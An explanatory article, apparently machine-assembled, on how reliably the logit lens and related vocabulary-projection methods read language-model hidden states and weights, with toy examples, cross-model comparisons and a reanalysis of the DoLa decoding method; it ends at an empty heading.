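# Reliability of projecting activations and weights into vocabulary space

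## How hidden states and weights are turned into token lists

Vocabulary projection is a family of techniques for expressing a language model's internals as words. Most language models are transformers, which compute with vectors, or lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that people can't interpret directly. Only a transformer's last step converts a vector into a score for each word the model can produce. Vocabulary projection applies that step to a vector from the middle of the model or to part of its weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training), then ranks the words by score. The best-known version is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied to GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT*.

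The logit lens requires no training and only one matrix multiplication per vector, which probably explains much of its popularity. Whether the resulting words are right depends on what someone takes them to show.

### From text to next-token probabilities

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Each model splits text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary entry. In the largest GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 numbers.

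The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier token positions (never later ones), and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position, so a ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model yields 480 hidden states, not counting the embeddings.

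After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a prediction:

- The final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. In GPT-2 it subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their spread and applies a learned adjustment to each entry.
- The unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, turns the normalised vector into scores. Multiplying a row and the vector entry by entry and adding up the products (a dot product) gives that token's score, its logit.
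- The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. These are the probabilities for the next token.

The model does this at every position, although only the last position matters for choosing the next word of a reply.

In a toy model without normalisation, the vocabulary is *cat*, *dog* and *fish*, and vectors have two entries. The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for *cat*, (0, 1) for *dog* and (−1, 0) for *fish*. A hidden state of (2, 1) then gives *cat* a logit of 1×2 + 0×1 = 2, *dog* a logit of 1 and *fish* a logit of −2. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the token list for this hidden state is *cat*, *dog*, *fish*.

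### The logit lens

Suppose (2, 1) comes from the middle of the toy model and the remaining layers add (−1, 2). The final hidden state is then (1, 3), and the model's actual prediction is *dog*.

| Token | Unembedding row | Logit from the middle state (2, 1) | Probability | Added by later layers | Final logit | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.72 | −1 | 1 | 0.12 |
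| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.27 | +2 | 3 | 0.87 |
| fish | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.01 | +1 | −1 | 0.02 |

The logit lens is the readout from the middle state. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give the general form. Write $h_\ell$ for the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ for what that layer adds, $L$ for the last layer and $W_U$ for the unembedding. Because layers only ever add, the model's output can start from any intermediate state:

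$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]$$

Nothing here is an approximation yet. The logit lens sets the sum, everything the later layers would have added, to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}[h_\ell]$$

Softmax then gives probabilities, and sorting the tokens by probability gives the list. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as what the model would predict if nothing more were added to the residual stream.

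That assumption is false for every layer but the last, and zero is a somewhat arbitrary substitute for the missing terms. Belrose and colleagues point out that if the later layers add something far from zero on average, the final steps receive a kind of vector that did not occur in training. The model may also use different coordinates at different depths. Two later methods correct the hidden state before applying the same readout. The tuned lens fits its correction to the model's final output, while the Jacobian lens (J-lens) multiplies the hidden state by the average derivative of final hidden states with respect to those at the layer being read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) writes the J-lens readout as $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$, and the logit lens is the case where $J_\ell$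 is the identity matrix.

The formula keeps the normalisation because training fitted the unembedding to normalised vectors, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) explains. The rescaling in this step affects the tokens' probabilities more than their order. Halving the toy state to (1, 0.5) leaves *cat* ranked first but lowers its probability from 0.72 to 0.57.

### Reading weights without running the model

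Weights can go through the same matrix. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, start from the fact that a feed-forward layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors. The input determines how much of each vector the layer adds, but the vectors themselves never change. So each vector $v$ has a token list of its own, which does not depend on any prompt:

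$$r = E\,v$$

Here $E$ is the matrix that produces the logits, and $r$ holds one score per token. If we ignore normalisation, the scores add up. If a single weight vector in the toy model's later layers supplied the whole (−1, 2), its list would be *dog* (2), *fish* (1), *cat* (−1), and these scores are the differences between the middle and final logits in the table.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended this to the attention weights. These are matrices, so the projection multiplies by the embedding on both sides and produces a score for every pair of tokens (about 2.5 billion pairs for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257). Practitioners keep only the top few scores for a vector or a matrix because the full list is too long to read, and this influenced the method. The exact algebra requires an inverse of the embedding matrix, but Dar and colleagues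 used the plain transpose because they found that the top entries under the standard inverse represent the full vector poorly. They also ignored normalisation, arguing that it changes only a vector's size, not its direction.

A token list computed from weights involves no prompt, so there is no particular output to compare it with, and it must be checked another way.

### Four claims, four tests

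Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, gave Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers *Austin*. At some middle layers *Texas* ranks high in the token list. Someone who finds it there might conclude any of the following:

- The list predicts what the model will output.
- The list names a known intermediate, a concept that the model must compute on the way to its answer but that appears in neither prompt nor output.
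- The direction that produces the word in the list has a causal effect on the output.
- The list states what the model believes.

These are separate claims, and evidence for one can be worthless for another.

#### Predicting the output

This claim is the easiest to check because we can run the full model on a large sample of text and compare each list with the final distribution. The crudest measure is how often the top tokens agree. A less strict measure is the rank, in the middle-layer list, of the token that is most likely in the final distribution. In the toy example, *dog* has rank 2, so the lens fails a top-1 test and passes a top-2 test. nostalgebraist used ranks because, in the middle layers of GPT-2, the final answer was often near the top of the list before it was first.

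KL divergence compares whole distributions. With $p$ for the model's final probabilities and $q$ for the lens's,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to tokens that $p$ favours. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and base-2 logarithms in bits. For the toy model it is 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.99 nats, so the order matters and KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense. After a reader's comment, nostalgebraist conceded this. The post had described GPT-2's guesses as moving along a path, with one jump away from the input and then a smooth approach to the output, but KL values cannot support that description.

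A good score here is not evidence that the lens can reveal the intermediate step, *Texas*, because a lens that showed *Austin* at every layer would predict the output perfectly without ever showing *Texas*.

#### Naming a known intermediate

Here the experimenter needs prompts whose intermediate steps are known in advance, and a rule for what counts as a hit. Usually the word must be among the k highest-scoring tokens (top-k), where k is often 5 or 10. Zahedi and colleagues wrote 46 prompts of the Dallas type about US cities and kept the 25 that the model answered correctly. At the city's token, the right state first entered the top five at a median layer of 22 with the logit lens and 7 with the J-lens. As a control, they tracked a wrong state taken from another prompt, which never entered the top five with either lens at that token.

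The control matters because a loose matching rule produces accidental hits. In another experiment, the same team searched for the model's final answer at every layer of every token before the model had written any reasoning. On puzzles about putting objects in order, the right answer ranked first in at least one logit-lens list in 7% of cases. A wrong answer from the same puzzle did so in 16–20% of cases, depending on the lens, so the 7% was not a signal. It would have looked like a faint one if the team had compared it only with random chance in a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

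The same word can appear as several tokens, with or without a leading space or a capital. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) sums the probabilities of such variants, while *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) accepts the first token of any spelling of an object's name if that token is in the top ten. A single token can also have several meanings. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives the example of *bug*, which has one row in the unembedding and therefore one score, whether the text is about insects or software.

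Failing to find a concept in the token list is harder to interpret than finding it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) points out that some intermediate results, such as a probability distribution, have no single token that names them. A top-k test for one of these would fail however clearly the model represented it.

#### Causal effect on the output

Projecting a hidden state into vocabulary space can reveal a word that the rest of the model doesn't use. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes projection evidence as correlational. To show that the information affects the output, the experimenter has to change the hidden state and run the remaining layers.

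Ablation removes something and measures what breaks. For a direction $d$ of length 1, the simplest version subtracts the hidden state's component along it: $h' = h - (h\cdot d)\,d$. Take the toy state (2, 1), whose list has *cat* on top, and remove the *cat* direction. That leaves (0, 1). If the later layers still add (−1, 2), the final state is (−1, 3) and *dog* keeps its probability of 0.87. The top word in the list had no bearing on the model's choice. (In a real model the later layers would respond to the change, which is why researchers run the experiment instead of working it out on paper.)

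Removing a component outright can also produce a state that never occurs in normal use, which may by itself change the output. Mean ablation instead replaces the component's value with its average over many inputs. This average can also be abnormal. Rai and colleagues give the example of values that lie on a circle, whose mean is at the centre, where none of the values lie. Resampling ablation avoids this by taking the value from another real input. With any of these methods, experimenters measure the change in one token's probability, in the gap between the logits of a right and a wrong answer, or in the whole distribution by KL divergence.

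Zahedi and colleagues swapped *Texas* for another state instead of deleting it. They removed the hidden state's component along the *Texas* direction and added four times that amount along the direction for another state, such as *California*. With J-lens directions, the swap at the city token produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, compared with 38% for logit-lens directions and none for random edits. Adding four times the original amount is a large change, but copying the entire hidden state from a prompt about a city in the other state worked only about as often as the J-lens swap, so that swap seems to capture most of what mattered at that token.

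*Texas* was also readable at the last token of the prompt, from layer 23 under the J-lens. The same swap there gave the new capital in at most 8% of pairs. On the Dallas prompt, it made the model answer *California*, so the direction did affect the output, but not as a step towards a capital. Only the swaps showed the difference between the two readings, which look alike on a heatmap.

The lenses can also miss information that is present in the hidden state and that the model is using. On prompts that asked for an antonym or a French translation, swapping the input word along either lens's direction worked at most 7% of the time, while copying in the other word's whole hidden state worked 80–88% of the time. The J-lens often showed only formatting tokens at those positions.

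#### Stating a belief

nostalgebraist wrote that the logit lens focuses on what GPT "believes" after each step, with the quotation marks, and added that it shows only some of what is going on. The quotation marks are easy to lose. A token list ranks words, whereas a belief is an attitude to a statement that can be true or false, so something has to connect the two before the claim even makes sense, for instance a comparison of the scores for *True* and *False* after a statement.

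*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Coherence means that it stays consistent when a statement is rephrased and that it is logically consistent, so a statement with a high score has a negation with a low score. Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output, in a way appropriate to belief.

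Accuracy on its own is weak evidence. The two philosophers had earlier re-examined probes (small classifiers trained on hidden states) that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. On one set of common facts, adding negated statements cut the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A token list that favours correct answers could fail in the same way.

Belrose and colleagues raise a different objection, to treating the layer-by-layer lists as a belief being revised. An observer should not be able to predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will move. If a lens systematically gives some words too much probability at early layers, anyone who knows this can predict the later correction, so at least part of the apparent revision comes from the lens.

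Use is the hardest requirement to test. One partial test is to intervene on a supposed truth direction, shifting it from true to false. If the model then judges statements less accurately, it was relying on that direction for something. But an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs and would use them for opposite purposes, so it is not obvious in advance how the intervention should change the output. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that no comprehensive test for use exists yet, because nobody has a good overall account of how a language model produces its text.

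## GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT: one readout, different results

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract and applied the logit lens at every second layer. The earliest layers sometimes give nonsense, such as *Garland*. Next there tend to be shallow guesses, which have the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, which the later layers refine. Some tokens skip a stage.

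The guesses were often wrong but plausible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top word piece was first *oreceptor*, then *oregressive* in later layers. After "model with 175", *million* ranked first in some earlier layers, but GPT-2's final prediction was a comma. The real text has *billion*. Words that GPT-2 copied from earlier in the text appeared late. When the phrase "when people say plasma" was repeated, GPT-2 correctly predicted *plasma*, but the word ranked first only in the very last layers.

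nostalgebraist was puzzled that the input token dropped from the top of the list after the first layer. A hidden state starts out as the embedding of the token just read, so one might expect the lists to shift gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output. After the first layer, however, they already looked more like guesses about the next word, though the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in so large a vocabulary.

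The evidence was a few passages and one family of models, and the post itself gives a reason why other models might behave differently.

### Rotating the whole model changes nothing

nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates the vector at each layer before doing anything else. No information would be lost, yet the hidden states would stop making sense when multiplied by the unembedding. The argument is right, but it depends on rotating some parts of the model and not others.

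A rotation turns all vectors together, without changing their lengths or the angles between them. As a matrix it is a $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, so $Q^\top$ undoes it. Suppose we rotate the entire residual stream of a finished model. We multiply the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$. Every matrix that reads from the stream, including the unembedding, gets a $Q^\top$ to compensate. Many recent models use a normalisation called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotation leaves that number alone, so $\mathrm{norm}(Qh) = Q\,\mathrm{norm}(h)$, and the logit lens on the rotated model gives

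$$(W_U Q^\top)\,\mathrm{norm}(Q h_\ell) = W_U Q^\top Q\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

This is the logit lens on the original model. Every prediction and every token list stays the same. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that the predictions stay the same, and used this result to compress models.

This rotation symmetry holds only under some conditions. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by a learned gain, and a rotation mixes the entries, so we first have to fold the gains into the matrices that come next. GPT-2's normalisation, LayerNorm, is harder to handle because it also subtracts the average. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this subtraction singles out one direction, the one in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by moving the subtraction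 into the matrices that write to the stream. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a case where the symmetry fails. Some models normalise a component's output before adding it to the stream, which puts the gain between the writing matrix and the stream, where it can't be folded into any matrix.

The coordinates of a residual stream are largely arbitrary, and separate training runs end up with different ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It measured the cosine of the angle between each token's output vector in one version and the same token's vector in the other (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). The average was 0.014. Rotating one whole set of vectors to best fit the other raised it to 0.669.

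### Rotating one layer changes the token list

The logit lens doesn't care which coordinates a model uses, as long as the layer being read and the unembedding share them. In the toy model, the middle state was (2, 1). Suppose the model stores it after a quarter turn, as (−1, 2), and the next layer turns it back before adding its usual (−1, 2). The final state and the model's answer, *dog*, stay the same. Only the lens reading differs:

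| How the model stores the middle state | Vector | *cat* | *dog* | *fish* | Token list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −2 | cat, dog, fish |
| Quarter turn | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 1 | dog, fish, cat |
| Half turn | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 | 2 | fish, dog, cat |
| Three-quarter turn | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 | −1 | cat, fish, dog |

All four models compute the same thing, but the lens can rank any of the three words first. The quarter turn moves *dog* to first place and reduces the KL divergence between the final distribution and the lens's from 0.82 to 0.28 nats. The lens looks better here only because of how the model happens to store its internal values.

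An ordinary transformer can't exactly rotate its hidden state differently at each block. The hidden state passes from layer to layer along a path with no matrix on it, and a layer can only add to it. Ashkboos and colleagues had to insert an extra matrix into that path to get a different rotation at each block. Without one, a layer would have to compute the difference between the rotated and unrotated states and add it. It could do so only approximately, because its input has been normalised, which discards the vector's length.

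nostalgebraist gives two reasons why training should keep the coordinates stable. First, a layer that adds nothing leaves the state as it was, so staying in the same coordinates is the easy option. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Very roughly, a change of size 4 in one layer costs 16, while four changes of size 1 cost 4 in total, so training favours many small steps. An experiment by Belrose and colleagues fits this account. They took Pythia 6.9B, one of a suite of open models built for research, and replaced each of its 32 layers in turn with one that adds nothing. Only the loss of the first layer did serious damage. If neighbouring layers used very different coordinates, removing any of them should have wrecked the predictions.

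But if each layer turned the state by 3 degrees, neighbouring layers would look nearly identical, yet after 30 layers the state would have turned the 90 degrees shown in the table.

A model can also change the direction that encodes a single word without rotating the whole state. One layer can write *Texas* along any direction, provided that a later layer reads it from there and writes whatever the output needs. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), only the last layers have to align with the unembedding. Ashkboos and colleagues had planned to use a single rotation for a whole model but dropped the idea when they saw that the signals at different blocks were not aligned. This suggests that residual connections alone don't keep every direction fixed across blocks, although they were looking at the directions in which the states vary most, which aren't necessarily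 the ones that encode words.

### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

In 2021 nostalgebraist extended the post with a notebook that applied the lens to models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. They included GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3. According to Belrose and colleagues, nostalgebraist found that the lens failed to extract useful information from GPT-Neo, and tried to rescue it by keeping the model's last layer:

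$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{ext}}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}[h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)]$$

The extended version sends the hidden state straight to the model's final layer, skipping the layers in between. The final layer can then convert it into output coordinates, if that is where the conversion happens. This helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues ran the extended version on GPT-Neo-2.7B with text from the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need" and found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32.

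The lens failed in another way on BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and OPT-125M, the smallest in a series from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top word was often the current input token. On BLOOM-560M, the lens gave that token a very high probability at many layers and positions.

The lists from BLOOM and OPT were readable, unlike GPT-Neo's, but useless as predictions. BLOOM and OPT, like GPT-2, use one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them, which is called weight tying. With tied weights, an embedding that goes straight into the lens tends to score highest for its own token. So the lists are probably accurate about the hidden state, which retains much of the original embedding. A rotation can't explain these lists, because a rotated embedding would no longer match its own row in the matrix. BLOOM and OPT look more like what nostalgebraist had expected to see in GPT-2,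 where early layers resemble the input.

### Possible causes

GPT-Neo is the harder case, and there are several candidate explanations.

In an informal measurement posted on a forum, the token embeddings of the smallest GPT-Neo (125 million parameters) had an average length of 11.4, and their mean vector had a length of about 11. Nearly all of each embedding is therefore a constant offset shared by every token. Subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine between two tokens' embeddings from 0.93 to 0.002.

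To see why this could ruin the lens, write the hidden state as $h = c + x$, where $c$ is the shared offset and $x$ depends on the text. If we ignore normalisation, the score for token $i$ is

$$w_i \cdot h = w_i \cdot c + w_i \cdot x$$

where $w_i$ is the token's row in the unembedding. The first term is the same for every text. If $c$ is much longer than $x$, that term decides the ranking, and the same few tokens come first everywhere. Suppose every middle state in the toy model carried an extra (−10, 0), which the last layer removed. The state (2, 1) would become (−8, 1), with *fish* on top, and so would almost any other state of ordinary size.

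An offset would also explain why keeping the last layer helped, if that layer removes the offset. But the measurement covers only the smallest model's embeddings, which doesn't establish that the offset is still there at layer 20 of the 2.7-billion-parameter version. Subtracting the average hidden state at each layer before applying the lens would be a direct test.

**Weight tying.** Lopardo and colleagues found that when a model uses one matrix for both input embeddings and output predictions, training shapes that matrix more for output than for input. In the first 1,000 training steps of a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the learning signal reaching the shared matrix came from the output side. The early layers therefore receive embeddings that are less suited to input. Even after a fitted correction, the readout at the input layer was 9.2 bits from the final distribution in the tied OLMo-1B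 and 7.0 bits in the untied version. Early-layer readouts were also worse in GPT-Neo, which is tied, than in Pythia, which has a similar architecture but separate matrices. Tying can't explain the difference between GPT-Neo and GPT-2, though, because both are tied. With only one training run per setting, some of the gap between tied and untied models may be due to chance.

In many transformers, a few entries of the hidden state, called outlier dimensions, vary far more than the rest. Belrose and colleagues found two in Pythia 12B, both first appearing at layer 4. When the hidden state is normalised, a large outlier shrinks the other entries. For example, if one entry of a 1,600-entry vector is 400 and the others are around 1, the root mean square is about 10, so RMSNorm reduces the outlier to about 40 and the others to about 0.1. The token list then depends heavily on which unembedding rows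 have a large value in the outlier's position. The logit lens skips the final layers, which may correct for this.

The same team also measured representational drift in Pythia 12B, meaning how the variation in hidden states changes across layers. They computed each layer's covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together, and scored how similar the matrices were. The two outlier entries dominated the comparison until they were removed. Similarity then declined smoothly as the layers got further apart, and the final layer often differed sharply from the ones just before it.

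Drift of this kind affects readability. When Belrose and colleagues fitted a correction for one layer and applied it to another, it lost more accuracy the less similar the two layers' covariance matrices were (rank correlation −0.78). But covariance measures coordinates only indirectly. It also changes when the content changes, for instance when a layer replaces information about the input with a prediction of the output. And it can stay the same when the coordinates change. For example, swapping two entries that vary equally and independently leaves the covariance matrix unchanged but can reorder the token list.

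None of these measurements compares GPT-2 with GPT-Neo at the layers where one is readable and the other isn't, so the cause of GPT-Neo's failure is still unknown. The offset seems the best candidate because it is so large and so specific to that model. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) treats the general problem as settled and attributes it to a rotated frame in the middle layers. Its evidence is that a learned linear correction raised decoding accuracy in those layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. However, such a correction can also stretch and shift the vectors or do some of the later layers' computation, so its success doesn't show that the states had been rotated.

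### A decoding method that depended on the lens

For a few years these differences mattered mostly to people studying how models work internally, but they became a practical problem once others built tools on the lens. DoLa (Chuang et al., 2024) uses it to make models more truthful. Its premise is that factual knowledge enters the prediction gradually in the later layers, so a word whose probability is still rising there is more likely to be correct.

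At each step, DoLa applies the logit lens to a set of earlier layers and picks the one whose distribution $q_P$ differs most from the final distribution $q_L$. It discards very improbable tokens and scores the others by how much they have gained:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)}$$

A word whose probability rises from 1% to 30% scores 3.4, while one that rises from 30% to 40% scores only 0.3, even though it is the model's top prediction.

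Chuang and colleagues had reported results only for the first generation of Llama, Meta's family of open models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often give false but plausible answers to. In the FACTOR test, a model must pick the true continuation of a news text. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on each test.

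| Model | TruthfulQA, plain | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, plain | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 85 | 86 |
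| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

Only Llama 1 improved clearly on both tests. These figures tend to overstate DoLa's benefit, because Da Silva and colleagues tried several settings for each model and kept the one that did best on the test itself. They also found a scoring error in the original work, which had treated DoLa's scores as log-probabilities. Correcting the error lowered Llama 1's result with DoLa from 0.64 to 0.52 on a second TruthfulQA measure, which allows several correct answers. Without DoLa, the result was 0.41.

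Their explanation is that the premise is wrong. When they tracked the correct and incorrect answers through the layers, both had low probabilities until a certain layer, which varied by model, and then both rose sharply together. Comparing the final layer with an earlier one therefore does little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

The poor results may also come from the lens itself. DoLa picks the layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. If the lens can't read a model's early layers, DoLa is likely to pick one where the lens's output is noise. The benchmark scores can't distinguish the two explanations, but DoLa's gains on Llama 1 didn't carry over even to Llama 2.

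### Newer models

GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT are now of mainly historical interest. More recent models are readable too, but usually only late.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. The KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction began to fall only around the middle of the model. The overlap between their top five tokens began to rise there too, and each layer's contribution shrank relative to the residual stream. They take this to mean that the second half of the model mostly refines a prediction, which would explain why the lens works there.

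The depth at which the logit lens starts to give readable results varies with the model and the test. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama 3 models short family stories ending in a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". In every model, the lens began to put a high probability on family words about two-thirds of the way through the layers. This happened earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, the probability rose and fell along the way. The test is easy because any of 14 family words counts, even a wrong one. In the Dallas experiment on Gemma-3-4B, the right state typically first appeared in the logit lens at a similar depth.

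On ordinary text, where only the model's actual next token counts, logit lens output becomes readable even later in the network. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, the lens showed almost nothing until a final phase. Across all eight models, that phase covered the last fifth of the layers on average. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) searched for traces of special training in versions of a 16-layer OLMo. The lens showed almost nothing above the noise at layer 7, and the clear results came from layers 14 and 15.

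*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) found a large difference between two speech-processing models in how often the model's final top token was among the lens's top three. The rate reached 40% in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero until layer 19 and then quickly approached 100%.

The widest survey, *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025), used the logit lens to treat each layer of 50 popular models as a separate language model and compared their predictions on 10,000 texts. The median divergence was 3.0 bits per byte of text between neighbouring layers and 2.2 between complete models of different types. Moving one layer therefore typically changed the lens's predictions more than replacing the whole model with one of a different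 type. However, Kishino and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers are noisy, and the divergence between neighbouring layers varied enormously, with a standard deviation of 13. Models of the same type followed similar paths, which suggests that a lens that works on one Llama 3 model will probably work on other Llama 3 models, but is much weaker evidence that it will work on a different family.

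Late readability is a fault only if we expect the lens to reveal everything a hidden state contains. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens over a trained alternative because they wanted to know how close each state was to one from which the answer could be read directly, so an unreadable layer 10 is a valid result for their purpose.

Lombardo and colleagues fitted a correction to each layer of their models. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the corrected lens ranked the final token first about 20% of the time from layer 1 onwards, where the plain lens found almost nothing. This is a serious limitation of the plain lens for anyone who wants to know what the model has already worked out. They conclude that the information was already present, in directions that the unembedding doesn't match. But a correction fitted on 226 million tokens can also learn that *States* tends to follow *United*,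 so some of that 20% may come from the correction predicting the next token from the input token, before the model had predicted anything.

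## Common words at the top of the list: bias from the unembedding

Some tokens score high on every prompt. The lens is biased if it predicts these tokens more often than the model itself does; otherwise it only reflects the model's predictions.

### Measuring the bias

Belrose and colleagues measure bias by comparing averages. They average the lens's probability for each token over a large sample of text, do the same for the model's final output, and take the KL divergence between the two:

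$$\text{bias}_\ell = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q_\ell)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the model's average distribution and $\bar q_\ell$ is the lens's at layer $\ell$. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even when the lens kept the model's last layer. This means the lens gave a typical token roughly a sixteenth to a thirty-second of the probability it should have had. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, a shortfall of about half a percent. Since even the much weaker Pythia 160M gets the average frequency of each word almost exactly right, an error of 4 bits suggests a fault in the readout.

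Averaging can't increase the disagreement between the lens and the model, so the lens's mean KL divergence on individual predictions is at least as large as its bias. A lens with low bias can still be inaccurate. For example, a lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the model's average distribution would have no bias.

The measure also doesn't show which tokens the lens favours, and they need not be common ones.

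### A word that always wins

We can show how a common word can reach the top of the list by adding a fourth token, *the*, to the toy model, with the unembedding row (1.5, 1.5). We use two hidden states from different texts, (2, 1) and (1, 2), and ignore normalisation as before.

| Token | Row | Logit from (2, 1) | Logit from (1, 2) | Average logit | (2, 1) minus average | (1, 2) minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
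| the | (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| fish | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

*The* ranks first for both states, with a probability of about 90%. Subtracting each token's average logit over the two states puts *cat* back on top for the first state. For the second state, *dog* and *fish* tie because their logits are above their averages by the same amount, although the original logit for *fish* is 3 lower. The corrected list ranks words by how far their logits are above average, which helps when looking for a known intermediate but does not predict the next token.

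The word *the* scores highest mainly because its row points in the direction that the two states share. The row is also more than twice as long as the others, but if it were shortened to length 1, it would still score 2.12 for both states, ahead of the 2 for *cat* or *dog*. The average of the two states is (1.5, 1.5), and subtracting it from each state before applying the lens gives the same corrected scores as in the table.

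### Where the preference comes from

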